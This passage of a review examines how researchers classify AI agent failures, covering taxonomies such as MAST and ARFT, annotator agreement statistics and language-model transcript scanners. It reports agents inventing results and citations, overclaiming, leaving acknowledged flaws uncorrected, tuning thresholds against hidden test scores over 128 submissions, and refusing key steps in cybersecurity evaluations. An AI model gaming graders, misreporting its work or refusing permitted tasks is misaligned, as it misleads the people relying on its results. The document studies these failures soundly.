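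Codex was good at recovering lost points by tuning its current solution further. Yan and colleagues conclude that it can recover but lacks a searchable memory of its earlier work. If they are right, an agent's failure to return to earlier work should count against the scaffold at least as much as the model.

The third difference concerns ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. In 78% of its edits to ensembles, Codex changed the weights on a fixed set of models. Top competitors most often added a new model, while MLEvolve mostly averaged copies of the same model trained with different random seeds. Annotators who recorded only whether the agent used an ensemble would have missed these differences.

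In the human histories, adding or replacing a member was associated with a 6.4 percentage point higher chance that the next version improved, while changing only the weights was associated with a 5.8 point lower chance. Yet people who adjusted weights more often also tended to finish higher on the leaderboard. That correlation may reflect longer and more persistent work, but taken together, the findings make it hard to call re-weighting a mistake in itself.

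### How well the comparison holds up

People worked on these competitions for weeks, while the agents had twelve hours, so some behaviour that looks characteristically human may only reflect having more time. For instance, returning to an old idea is more attractive after two weeks of failed alternatives than after an afternoon. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't match the budgets, and treat the human histories as a reference for public practice instead of a control group.

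The histories are also incomplete. Competitors run experiments on their own machines, copy from public notebooks and sometimes upload a cleaned-up version afterwards. In the paired subset, 21% of the human histories contain at least one version that nearly duplicates somebody else's code. An apparent change of direction might therefore reflect several days of unsaved work or code copied from a public notebook. The agents had instructions not to look at other people's solutions.

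This especially affects the pivot rate, because a rate per transition depends on how often somebody saves. The median human history has 20 versions, so a 25% pivot rate means about five changes of direction. The longest Codex run has a pivot rate of only 2.1%, but it changed direction about 21 times over 1,017 transitions, more than the typical person did. The transitions also seem to use a finer unit than the published versions, since Yan and colleagues list 1,695 transitions for ten Codex runs but only 579 versions for all 18.

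The 9% figure for Codex is also uncertain because the rate depends heavily on how the runs are combined. Pooling all 1,695 transitions gives 2.8%, but 73% of them come from one competition. Averaging the ten runs' separate rates gives 13.4%, but two very short runs raise that average. Those two have 15 transitions between them and rates of about 60%, while the other eight are all below 5%. The published 9% matches neither result and may come from the comparison that matched Codex to human versions in a similar state. Codex probably changes direction on a smaller share of its edits than people do, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

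MLEvolve's lack of returns may be largely due to how returns were measured. A tree search can go back to an old approach by growing a new branch from an earlier node. Yan and colleagues split the tree into separate paths, so the new branch appears to continue directly from the earlier node, and the detour in between falls on a different path. Their dataset records reuse across branches separately, but they count returns only within a path. The result for Codex is more convincing because its work forms a single sequence.

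Merging identical versions creates a similar problem. Yan and colleagues report that agents very rarely re-ran unchanged code to check a result, but merging would remove many such checks from the record. Jaffe and Sherburn's finding about random seeds is better evidence that agents seldom check results this way, since they read the transcripts themselves.

The agents also had a different grader, which their instructions let them run locally as often as they liked, whereas Kaggle limits daily submissions. Unlimited scoring makes it easy to keep adjusting the weights of an ensemble, which could partly explain why Codex preferred to do that. It can't be the whole explanation, because MLEvolve had the same task prompt and spent no more of its effort on ensembles than people did.

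Yan and colleagues tested several of these objections. They restricted the human data to scored versions, which are closer to what the agents' records contain. They also applied the human selection rules to the agents, as far as possible, and separately added more twelve-hour agent runs. With only scored human versions, the gap between Codex and humans in ensemble work barely changed, from 13.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The gap in debugging fell from 11.4 to 8.0 points, so some of it probably came from people saving broken code that an agent's record would leave out.

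All the gaps checked this way remained, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero, even after allowing for dependence between transitions from the same run. The checks cover debugging, ensembles, model changes and the overall mix of activities, but not pivots or returns. With the extra runs, the overall distance between Codex and humans fell from 0.077 to 0.041 bits, although some of those runs probably used the planning prompt, which was meant to make the agent work more like a person.

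Both scaffolds used the same small model, gpt-5.4-mini, so the model alone cannot explain why one pivoted on 9% of transitions and the other on 58%. Using only one model also means that the findings may not apply to stronger models, or even to other small ones. When Yan and colleagues ran their software on a one-hour attempt by Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, they classified 36% of the intents as exploration, compared with 8% for top competitors. One short run is weak evidence, but it was very different from Codex's narrow tuning.

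The agent's working style may not have been the main problem in some runs. One of the seven competitions is scored by AUC, a ranking measure on which random guessing scores 0.5. Codex without the planning prompt scored at best 0.545 there, even though its two runs included 268 transitions. Something basic was probably wrong with the data, the model or the submission file. The four labels record what Codex edited, but finding the fault would require reading the code and the transcript.

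## Failure taxonomies built by expert coding of transcripts

In open coding, annotators read transcripts without a fixed list of labels, describe each problem in their own words, and then build categories from those notes. This lets them record failures that nobody thought to put on a list. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published the method in 1967 as part of what they called grounded theory. Several research groups now use it to build failure taxonomies for AI agents.

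### Open coding step by step

Annotators start by choosing varied runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, based on 150 transcripts from five such systems, covering both programming and mathematics. Choosing for variety reveals more kinds of failure, but it means that counts from the sample don't show how common each kind is.

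The annotators then read each transcript and write down what goes wrong. In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators read step by step and wrote a memo at every failure, giving the step number, a short description and a reason. The description has to stay close to the transcript so that another reader can check it. For the invented run on leaf diseases, "saves class numbers where the brief requires names" would be a good memo, but "careless" would not. The *AgentRx* annotators marked every failure in a run before choosing the critical one, which makes it harder to settle on the first plausible explanation and stop reading.

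Next, they compare memos across runs, merge those that describe the same problem, and split any category that covers two different ones. Each category needs rules for what it includes and excludes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a taxonomy of failures in automated research called ARFT, shows why. In one run, a classifier gave the same answer for every input and scored 16.7%, which is chance level. The agent presented this failure as a discovery about biology. The paper labels the run "artifacts as insights" rather than "result hallucination" because the number came from a real, though broken, program.

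Some cases remain borderline whatever the rules. Another agent was combining results from several animal-feed trials but could not read the tables in one paper. It filled in the missing averages from an assumed baseline, then reported effect sizes with confidence intervals. Fei and colleagues classify this as result hallucination, but concede that it is close to another category because some of the inputs were real and the agent described the step as a "reconstruction".

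Several people then apply the draft categories to the same transcripts and discuss every disagreement. Cemri and colleagues had three annotators do this in three rounds of five transcripts each. The discussions alone took about ten hours. The annotators added, merged and removed categories during the process.

The process ends at "saturation", when new runs add no new category. Fei and colleagues recorded problems that fitted none of their patterns, and added a pattern when such a problem kept recurring. After reaching saturation, the *AgentRx* annotators froze their definitions and went back over the earlier runs, which they had read using cruder categories. They also labelled one set of runs using only the frozen definitions, which helps check whether the categories suit runs that were not used to create them.

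A taxonomy can reach saturation and still miss some failures. If a failure affects 1% of runs, a random sample of 150 runs has a 22% chance of missing it. If it affects 5% of runs in only one of five systems, and the sample has 30 runs from that system, the chance of missing it is 21%. A new kind of agent can also fail in ways that no earlier sample could have contained.

### MAST

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. "System design issues" include repeating steps and not recognising that the task is complete. "Inter-agent misalignment" includes withholding information from a teammate, and "task verification" includes stopping early and approving wrong output. Six experts spent more than 20 hours each on the 150 transcripts, which average over 15,000 lines. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label a larger set of 1,642 transcripts.

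Step repetition has the highest reported prevalence of the 14 failure modes, at 15.7%. The modes' percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all labels, not of runs. A run can have several labels, so step repetition probably affects more than 15.7% of runs.

The category names also imply causes. Cemri and colleagues classify disobeying the task specification as a system design issue, although they list the model's own limits as a possible cause. They chose to focus on failures that better system design might prevent. About 44% of the labels fall under system design issues, but this doesn't show that design caused 44% of the failures.

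Some of MAST's failure modes don't apply to other kinds of agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams in which each agent keeps its own private context. Three MAST modes, including lost conversation history, don't occur in these teams, but new ones do, such as failing to discover a teammate's useful ability. Much of MAST's inter-agent category also doesn't apply to a single agent training a model.

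*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's list of failure modes, unchanged, to agents that carry out investigations, and its results show why it is useful to label successful runs too. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones. For Gemini-3-Flash the figures were 66% and 14%. Counting only failed runs would have made incorrect verification look like the cause of almost every GPT-OSS-120B failure. The paper's overall prevalence figures can't be treated as a second measurement of MAST's, because the ones it lists match those of Cemri and colleagues to within rounding and were probably taken from them.

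### The structure of ARFT

ARFT is closer to machine-learning engineering. It belongs to AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 research tasks that Fei and colleagues derived from published papers. The agent is told what the field believed and which problem remained open, but not the paper's method or findings. It has four hours to plan a study, search the literature, run and analyse experiments, write a report and review its own work. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task once, giving 800 runs that averaged 92 steps.

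The annotators examined code, data files and logs as well as the messages. Three experts tested the draft taxonomy on 50 runs over five rounds, and an agent judge then labelled all 800.

Fei and colleagues give two accounts of where their 45 patterns came from. In the main text, they credit experts who read the runs without a checklist, but in an appendix they say the patterns came from the agent judge's free-form notes. In those notes, the judge already had to assign each problem to a research stage and one of four root causes. Open coding may therefore have produced the patterns, but probably not the two axes that organise them.

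The stage axis records where a failure appears. It has six patterns for ideation, six for retrieval, eight for execution, seven for analysis, four for writing and six for self-review. Another eight form a cross-stage layer for problems such as gradual drift from the goal or a small early mistake that spreads. The other axis groups the same 45 patterns by root cause.

| Root cause | What it covers | Patterns | Share of hits | Most common pattern, with share of runs |
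|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding and faithfulness | Claims that the code, data, logs or literature don't support | 12 | 31.0% | Conclusion doesn't follow from the method (77.5%) |
| Cognitive depth and adaptability | Shallow search, passive self-review, failure to change plans | 13 | 27.6% | Agent names a serious flaw but doesn't correct it (82.5%) |
| Scientific integrity and alignment | Shortcuts, hidden negative results, conclusions fixed in advance | 13 | 33.5% | Overclaiming (78.1%) |
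| Engineering robustness | Crashes, unchecked data, unusable files | 7 | 7.9% | Execution faults and numerical instability (25.8%) |

A run counts as one hit for each pattern it clearly shows, however often the problem occurs in that run. There are 12,712 hits, about 16 per run. The agent judge was told to find 25 to 40 problems in most runs, so the total partly reflects that instruction.

### What the counts show

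The 7.9% for engineering robustness understates how much trouble agents have with code and machines relative to the other groups, because engineering has only seven patterns to count, while the other groups have 12 or 13 each. The average engineering pattern appears in 18% of runs, compared with 34% to 41% for the average pattern in the other groups, so engineering problems are less common by a factor of about two, not four.

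A share of hits also does not measure how much damage each problem does. One agent did competent work on a chemistry problem but left two pairs of brackets out of its results file, so the grader could not read the file and the run scored zero. Agents failed to deliver working files in 8% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 54% of runs with Qwen3.7-max, although both models used the same scaffold.

The most common pattern is "uncorrected self-awareness", which appears in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%). The agent names a serious flaw while reviewing its work, then reports the conclusion anyway. In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling loads with a neural network, and found that the simple model did 22.4% better. But the network had barely learned anything. Its R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.076, while the agent expected more than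 0.6. In its review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% in its abstract instead of retraining the network, which would have taken little work.

The task instructions help to explain the 82.5%. They tell the agent to write its report, reread it as a sceptical reviewer and add a section naming the weakest point. The instructions include a call for honest hedging, but don't tell the agent to repair the weakness. An agent that follows them literally will nearly always leave a written criticism next to an unchanged conclusion, and the label then depends on how serious the annotator considers the criticism. The figure is good evidence that agents seldom act on a flaw unless told to, but it doesn't show how often they would spot one unprompted or what they would do if the instructions required a fix.

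Comparing models brings out a difference between unsupported claims and invented evidence.

| Pattern | All runs | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion doesn't follow from the method | 77.5% | 72% | 81% |
| Code differs from the stated method | 72.1% | 54% | 87% |
| Claim can't be traced to code or logs | 60.5% | 46% | 77% |
| Invented methods or citations in the report | 39.0% | 14% | 66% |
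| Invented or untraceable sources | 26.4% | 13% | 61% |
| Invented results | 15.6% | 3% | 36% |

Fei and colleagues count five patterns as unsupported claims, the first three in the table and two others. Each model has between 288 and 350 hits across the five, so the highest total is only 1.2 times the lowest. Hits for the three patterns for invented evidence vary more, from 34 for Opus 4.8 to 133 for gpt-5-mini, almost four times as many. Differences between scaffolds can't explain all of this variation, because the six models that ran in Claude Code still range from 34 to 105.

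Part of the contrast is arithmetic, since a problem that affects most runs of every model can't vary by a factor of four. In percentage points, untraceable claims vary almost as much between models (31 points) as invented results do (33). Only the first pattern in the table is really stable. Fei and colleagues attribute the patterns shared by all eight combinations to an underlying deficit in the models, although six of the eight used the same scaffold.

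They also contrast the agents with a human researcher who checks results, fixes problems and changes plans. But they didn't code any human projects with the same 45 patterns, so we don't know how often overclaiming would appear in comparable human drafts.

### How far ARFT applies to machine-learning engineering

In 70 of the 100 tasks, the environment gives the agent no signal of whether it is getting closer to a good answer. The other 30 have an explicit metric, and many look like ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as detecting network intrusions or learning to solve differential equations from examples. Fei and colleagues say they report the two types separately, but their published hit counts pool all 100 tasks. There are therefore no separate failure rates for the 240 runs on tasks with a metric, which matter most for machine-learning engineering.

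Pooling runs from different kinds of tasks can hide large differences between them. The pattern for fitting the grader or leaking test data has 81 hits, or 10.1% of all runs. If all 81 came from tasks with a metric, the rate for those tasks would be 34%.

Some of ARFT's stages may not apply to MLE-bench, where an agent doesn't have to search the literature, write a report or review one. Those three stages account for 39% of ARFT's hits. Leaving them out would raise engineering robustness from 7.9% of all hits to 10.6% of the remaining ones, so their inclusion doesn't explain why its share is small.

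The execution patterns carry over best. In one image-processing run, a large pretrained model hung because jobs the agent had killed were still tying up the graphics processor. The agent decided instead that the software didn't work properly on the new processor. It recognised the real cause at one point, but abandoned the pretrained model anyway and submitted a weaker one it had trained itself. Another agent started its forecasting models in the background, asked the user what to do next and ended its turn. No user was there to answer, and the scaffold killed the job before it produced anything.

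ARFT is less useful for an agent that spends its effort on the wrong part of a problem. One task had six subproblems, and the score was the average improvement over a reference solution. The agent's average was −2.03, mostly because one subproblem scored −12.1. The agent wrote that this subproblem dominated the score, tried once to improve it, and then spent its remaining effort on one where it already beat the reference. Raising that one from 0.38 to 0.79 moved the average to −1.96. Halving the −12.1 would have raised the average by one point. Fei and colleagues label the run "baseline and ablation deficit", but they define that pattern in terms of missing comparisons and don't mention misdirected effort.

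### Choices in designing a scheme

The same transcripts can produce very different results depending on how annotators set up their labels, starting with what each label applies to. AgentRx labels single steps and stores the labels in order, so a reader can follow the chain from the first unrecoverable failure to the last. MAST and ARFT label whole runs, which takes less work but loses the order. An agent that crashes once and recovers can get the same ARFT label as one that spends forty steps on crashes.

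A scheme can also allow one label per run or several. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 failed coding-agent runs into five mutually exclusive types. One type covers runs in which an unrepaired interaction or environment failure prevented the agent from finishing or submitting. The five shares add up to 100%, which makes them easy to compare, but a run with two faults gets only one label. Eliminating one type of failure would also raise the other types' shares, even though those failures would be no more common than before.

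ARFT allows any number of labels per run. It finds that agents missed critical flaws in 62.8% of runs and named flaws without correcting them in 82.5%, so at least 45% of runs have both problems. Multiple labels preserve this overlap but don't show which problem caused the agent to fail. *AgentRx* combines the two approaches by recording every failure and marking one as critical.

Labels for causes are more useful than labels for symptoms to someone repairing an agent, but they require more interpretation. Cemri and colleagues give the example of an agent that lacks information it needs, which may be because a teammate withheld it, the agent ignored it, or the system dropped it from the context. A single "missing information" label would be easy to apply consistently, but each cause calls for a different repair. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of terminal-based coding agents, criticises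 MAST for describing failures without explaining them, and links how a failure happens to why it happens.

Classifying failures by stage is usually easier than classifying them by mechanism, because the position in the transcript often identifies the stage. ARFT uses both, which connects problems that would otherwise appear unrelated, such as shallow literature search and passive self-review. But its two axes can interfere with each other, so the same behaviour can count towards either of two root causes. An agent that admits a flaw and then ignores it is coded under "integrity" if this happens during analysis, but under "depth" if it happens during self-review. Fei and colleagues use the forecasting run with the broken neural network to illustrate the analysis pattern, even though the agent admitted the flaw in the review.

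The taxonomies also differ in how finely they divide failures. *Pairing Matters* has five categories, MAST has 14 and ARFT has 45. Narrow categories can reveal differences between models. A single category for fabrication would have hidden that gpt-5-mini had 61 runs with invented or untraceable sources but only six with invented results, while Qwen3.7-max had 25 with such sources and 36 with invented results. But some of ARFT's patterns are too rare to compare between models. "Hallucinated reviewing", in which an agent reports errors that don't exist, has three hits, all of which Fei and colleagues consider borderline.

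ARFT's 45 patterns don't always separate deliberate gaming from ordinary mistakes. One agent sent 128 submissions to the scoring service and used the scores on the hidden test data to choose its classification thresholds. ARFT puts this in the same category as accidental data leakage. Anyone who wanted to count the two separately would have to reread the runs in that category.

### Normal research mistaken for failure

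Research involves many ideas that turn out to be wrong, and an annotator has to decide which of them count as failures. Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026), in *Report2Alpha-Bench*, faced this problem with agents that look for ways to predict stock returns. Each agent starts from a broker's research report and spends seven rounds writing and improving formulas that score every stock every day. It sees how the formulas perform on market data from 2022 and 2023, and the grader tests them on data from 2024 and 2025. Four models each worked on seven reports, for 28 runs in total.

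A language model labelled the runs under written rules, and one of its labels was "direction or scale error". In ten runs, the agents found in the first round that higher scores went with lower returns, the opposite of what they had assumed, and they later reversed the direction. On review, Zhang and colleagues removed the label from all ten runs because this is normal research behaviour. The relabelling alone cut the rate of direction or scale errors from 11 of 28 runs (39%) to one (4%) in the published results.

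The removal is easy to defend because the agents tested an assumption, found it was wrong and acted on the evidence, as the task asked them to do. Yan and colleagues found similar setbacks in the work of nearly all top Kaggle competitors. A rule could exclude any error that the agent finds with its own experiment and corrects before submitting.

Such a rule could still miss some real mistakes. Reversing a formula after seeing the results gives the agent another chance to fit noise in the training data, and the original reasoning for the formula may no longer apply. The transcript can look the same whether the agent has learned something or overfitted, so performance on the 2024 and 2025 data is better evidence of which happened.

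Zhang and colleagues use numerical rules for some other labels, which removes the need for judgement but creates sharp boundaries. They measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. A run counts as overfitted if this ratio falls by at least 1.5 between the training and test periods and ends below 2, the minimum for a passing score. In one run by gpt-6.1-terra, the ratio fell from 3.15 to 1.93. The run scored zero, but the drop was only 1.22, so it has no failure label. The other eight failed runs each have at least one, as do two of the 19 that passed.

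## How far annotators agree with one another

Numerical rules can determine only a few labels. The rest require someone to read the run and make a judgment, and readers may disagree. Researchers therefore ask several people to label the same runs independently and measure how often the labels match. They usually use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches two people would get by chance.

### Cohen's kappa in two examples

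The formula compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the chance agreement, p_e. The second is the agreement expected if both annotators handed out their labels at random, each at their own usual rates:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two annotators check 100 runs for a common failure, such as overclaiming. They both say yes to 45 runs and both say no to 45, and the ten disagreements split evenly. Raw agreement is 90%. Each annotator said yes to half the runs, so by chance they would both say yes 25% of the time and both say no 25% of the time. The expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

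Now suppose they check for something rare, such as leaked test data. They both say yes to two runs and both say no to 88, and the ten disagreements again split evenly. Raw agreement is still 90%. But because each annotator says yes to only seven runs, chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87, and kappa falls to about 0.23.

The annotators may have been equally careful both times. If each makes five mistakes in 100 runs, and never on the same run as the other, a failure that affects half the runs can produce the first result. If the failure affects only two runs and all the mistakes are false alarms, they produce the second result. Rare failure types therefore tend to get a low kappa even from good annotators. The low kappa is still a reason for caution, because five of the seven runs each annotator marks would be false alarms, and either annotator's labels would give a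 failure rate of 7% instead of 2%.

Kappa is also less stable for rare failures. If the annotators both agreed on yes for one of their ten disagreements, kappa would rise from 0.80 to 0.82 in the first example and from 0.23 to 0.35 in the second. If neither annotator ever uses a label, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Other measures

Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators who each give every run one label. With three annotators, researchers can average the kappas of the three pairs or use Fleiss's kappa. Fleiss's kappa is based on the share of annotator pairs that agree on each run, and it estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' labels combined. It also works when different people label different runs, as long as every run gets the same number of labels.

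Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing labels and lets researchers weight disagreements by how serious they are. It equals 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Weighting disagreements helps when annotators have to name the decisive step. In the invented run on leaf diseases, annotators who pick steps 14 and 15 disagree much less than annotators who pick steps 6 and 15. Cohen's kappa in its basic form counts both cases as complete disagreement. Alpha can also give partial credit when annotators attach several labels to a run and only some match.

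### Nine categories and a checklist

The annotators in *AgentRx* give each failed run one category based on its decisive error, called the critical failure. Each category has a few yes-or-no questions. For instance, annotators choose between an invalid invocation and a system failure by checking whether the error message shows a malformed request or a lost connection.

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for three sets of runs: customer-service tasks from τ-bench, cloud incidents handled by Microsoft's Flash agent, and web and file tasks handled by Magentic-One, a team of agents.

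| Category | What the annotator has to establish | Runs, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence | The goal was right, but the agent skipped, reordered or added steps | 26 |
| Invention of new information | The agent relied on a claim with no basis in its evidence | 9 |
| Invalid invocation | A tool rejected a malformed call | 0 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent's reasoning contradicts or omits part of a tool's output | 37 |
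| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the goal or its constraints | 10 |
| Under-specified user intent | Necessary information was missing, and the agent went ahead or failed to ask | 21 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do what the user wanted | 5 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked a sound plan | 9 |
| System failure | A connection or service failed | 8 |

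Three annotators independently labelled 30 runs from these collections. The three pairs had kappas of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, and *AgentRx* reports a mean of 0.89. If the 30 runs had the same mix of categories as the table, chance agreement was about 0.18, and each pair disagreed on two or three runs. One more disagreement would lower a pair's kappa by about 0.04. Agreement was high, but the sample is too small to measure it precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval for a single pair runs from 0.78 to 1.

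We can also learn little about the rarer categories from this sample. With this mix, 30 runs would include about one case of "intent not supported" and none of "invalid invocation". The zero for invalid invocation is doubtful, since the appendix shows a τ-bench run with that root cause.

A single kappa also doesn't show whether the annotators agreed on the step as well as the category. *AgentRx* asks annotators for both but doesn't report separate agreement figures, and annotators can agree on the category while choosing different steps. In one Magentic-One run, the annotators marked 22 failures. The first ten, between steps 5 and 60, are all labeled "instruction or plan adherence", mostly because the browsing agent kept failing to find information for a particular date. If one annotator chose step 5 as critical and another chose step 60, they would agree on the category but be 55 steps apart.

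Step agreement depends on the length of the run too. Two people guessing at random would often pick the same step in Flash runs, which have a median of three steps, but almost never in τ-bench runs, which have a median of 36. A useful figure for step agreement would have to be reported separately for each collection.

The agreement study includes none of the 45 runs that the annotators labelled using only the frozen definitions, so it doesn't test the categories on unfamiliar material.

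### Five rounds on fifty runs

Fei and colleagues developed ARFT over five rounds. In each round, three experts labeled 50 runs independently and then revised the categories together. The rounds ended when the experts reached consensus, with a kappa of 0.85.

The description implies that the experts annotated the same 50 runs in every round. If so, 0.85 overstates how well a new annotator would agree with them. By the fifth round, the experts could remember how they had settled the difficult cases, and they had rewritten the definitions to fit those cases. They had also discussed distinctions that may never have reached the written rules. Stopping once agreement is high adds a further bias, because a round where agreement is high by chance is more likely to be the last. The problem is similar to reporting a model's accuracy on the data used to tune it. A fairer test would be to have someone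 who missed the discussions apply the written definitions to runs that nobody had discussed.

The single figure also averages patterns that differ greatly in difficulty. The average kappa would be 0.85 if all 45 patterns had a kappa near that value, or if 40 had a kappa of 0.93 and five had 0.21.

Pooling the labels before calculating kappa would cause another problem, because annotators who know that some patterns are much more common than others will match fairly often without reading anything. Each expert made 2,250 yes-or-no decisions, one for every pattern in every run. If two people ticked each pattern at random, at its published rate across the 800 runs, their expected kappa would be zero for every individual pattern but about 0.25 for the pooled decisions. Fei and colleagues don't explain how they combined the patterns or the three experts, so some of the 0.85 may come from this effect.

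Fei and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was uneven. Experts could settle some cases by opening a file, for example to see whether the code contradicted the report, but had to judge the agent's reasoning in others. Fei and colleagues therefore have less confidence in the patterns grouped under "cognitive depth", though they give no separate kappa for them. These patterns include "uncorrected self-awareness", so its 82.5% rate comes from the part of the taxonomy they trust least.

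The published counts also hint at which categories have unclear boundaries, which an overall kappa would not show. The agent judge recorded "partial" cases, where it raised a problem but qualified it, as well as clear ones. For "frame-lock", in which the agent never looks beyond a narrow set of hypotheses, there are 184 clear cases and 309 partial ones, so the failure rate ranges from 23% to 62% depending on how many partial cases an annotator counts. For circular validation, in which an agent tests its claim in a way that cannot fail, adding the partial cases only raises the rate from 69% to 71%.

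### A second annotator with fresh cases

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, come closer to testing a new annotator. They classified 1,196 failures described in GitHub issues and pull requests and 397 in research papers. Each failure gets four labels: its source (the agent, something outside it, or both), the stage of work, the capability involved, and one of 65 specific types.

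In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because the rules left borderline cases unclear. Li and colleagues revised the rules, then trained a second annotator on a separate set of cases. The second annotator then labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 from papers without seeing any earlier labels.

| Label | Kappa, GitHub | Approximate raw agreement, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
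| Source of the failure | 0.71 | 85% | 0.79 |
| Stage of work | 0.69 | 88% | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 0.67 | 82% | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 70% | 0.72 |

The kappas for stage and type are nearly equal, even though the annotators probably gave the same stage in 88% of cases and the same type in only about 70%. Chance agreement is high for stage because more than three quarters of the GitHub failures belong to a single stage, and low for type because there are 65 types. The 88% and 70% figures are estimates that assume the 150 cases had the same mix of labels as the whole GitHub collection.

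The kappa of 0.71 for source is the most relevant figure for deciding whether to blame the model or its surroundings. It implies that the two annotators disagreed about the source in roughly 22 of the 150 cases. It is almost no evidence of how well they agree on failures with a shared cause, such as when a tool returns a malformed response and the agent doesn't check it. Only ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures are labelled "mixed", so a typical sample of 150 would contain one.

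These kappas are lower than those for ARFT and AgentRx, as one would expect from an annotator who was new to the cases. The difference is only suggestive, because the schemes have different numbers of categories and use different material. In one respect, the second annotator had an easier job than someone reading transcripts. Developers had already described the problems, often with an explanation or a fix, and a language model had split the reports into single faults, which a person then checked. Annotators who must find a failure in a log of several hundred steps have many more chances to disagree. The second annotator also reviewed 50 steps that contained no failure, which could have shown how often people disagree about whether anything went wrong, but Li and colleagues don't report that result.

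### Studies with no agreement figure

None of the papers on MLAgentBench, MLE-bench, ML-Dev-Bench, MLRC-Bench and MLR-Bench reports how far human annotators agreed on failure labels. Of the three studies above, only ARFT includes machine-learning engineering tasks, and its kappa combines them with other tasks.

The time annotation takes is probably one reason. Annotators in *AgentRx* needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours to label all 170 runs once. At that pace, three people labeling the same 30 runs would need about 33 hours in total. ARFT's research runs would take longer because they come with code and data to inspect.

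Without an agreement figure, it is hard to tell whether failure rates differ because of the agents or because of the annotators. The relabelling in Report2Alpha-Bench cut one failure rate from 39% to 4%. If two papers reported those rates for two models, a reader could easily conclude that the second model was much better.

### When annotators agree and are wrong

Annotators who share a definition can reach a kappa of 1 with one another and still disagree with annotators who use a different definition. One Magentic-One run appears in both *AgentRx* and Who&When, an earlier dataset of failed multi-agent runs. The Who&When annotators attributed the failure to step 3, where the browsing agent could not open the documents it needed. *AgentRx* attributes it to step 33, because the team recovered from the first problem by switching to a file-handling agent, which then tried to read a PDF that did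 not exist.

Two annotators can also agree on a label without having decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. "Under-specified user intent" is the largest category for τ-bench, with 13 of 39 failures. In one of them, the task called for a black lamp without specifying which of several the customer wanted, so *AgentRx* attributes the failure to the simulated user. The same label applies when an agent could have asked for a missing detail and didn't.

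Labels can be checked against how developers fixed the failures. Li and colleagues looked at 50 failures involving actions such as tool calls and found a visible fix for 17, of which annotators had attributed ten to outside causes and seven to the agent. Developers had fixed all ten by changing something other than the agent, and had changed the agent itself in four of the seven. These results are encouraging, but they aren't independent evidence that the labels are right, because the case descriptions included any available fix and the annotators may have used it to choose the label.

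Annotators can also agree on a wrong label because they all lack the same evidence. In one of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent calculated the error of weather forecasts but divided by the number of latitudes in the grid, 121, instead of the number of longitudes, 240. This made every error about 41% too large, but comparisons between forecasts were still correct, so the report looked sound. Annotators who read only the report would probably all have marked this part as correct, and their agreement would have raised kappa.

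Another run scored zero because the automated judge was unavailable. The agent had also wrongly reported that removing half of a neural network's connections halved its energy use, when the saved results showed no change. Annotators who had the transcript and the score, but not the recorded reason for the zero, could easily have agreed that this mistake was why the run failed.

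## Classifying transcripts with language models

One person working at the pace of the *AgentRx* annotators would take about 270 to 320 hours to label the 800 runs behind ARFT once. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. Many researchers therefore have a language model assign the labels and have people check a sample of them.

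### From a question to a tested classifier

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe how to do this. They use the word "scanner" for any program that looks for a pattern in transcripts, whether it searches for fixed phrases or puts a question to a language model. Their seven steps are:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Gather the transcripts in a database, with details such as the model, task and score.
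3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into a specific one, with signs that a scanner can detect.
5. Build a scanner, try it on a few transcripts and refine it.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to flag faulty runs or test a hypothesis.

In their example, Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs at the second step. That could be a mistake in a study of failures, because a run killed for using too much memory may well look incomplete.

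A scanner that uses a language model needs a rubric, the written rules for assigning each label. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading examples, and narrowing the question until the rubric states what a run must contain to get the label. A rubric for "skipped the format checker" in MLE-bench could require that the agent had a checker, submitted a file, and did not check that file after last changing it. Ordinary code could test all three conditions from the tool calls. "Misunderstood the checker's error message" would need a language model or a person, because it requires interpreting the agent's reasoning.

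Dubois and colleagues illustrate their steps with agents that did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. In some transcripts, agents refused to carry out key steps, so the researchers first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed many refusals because the models phrased them differently. The researchers then wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and tried it on 10 transcripts, then 20. The scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to clarify the scanner's job.

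They also recommend asking the model to explain its answer before giving a label and to cite the passages it relied on, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. An "other" category can reveal failures that the rubric missed.

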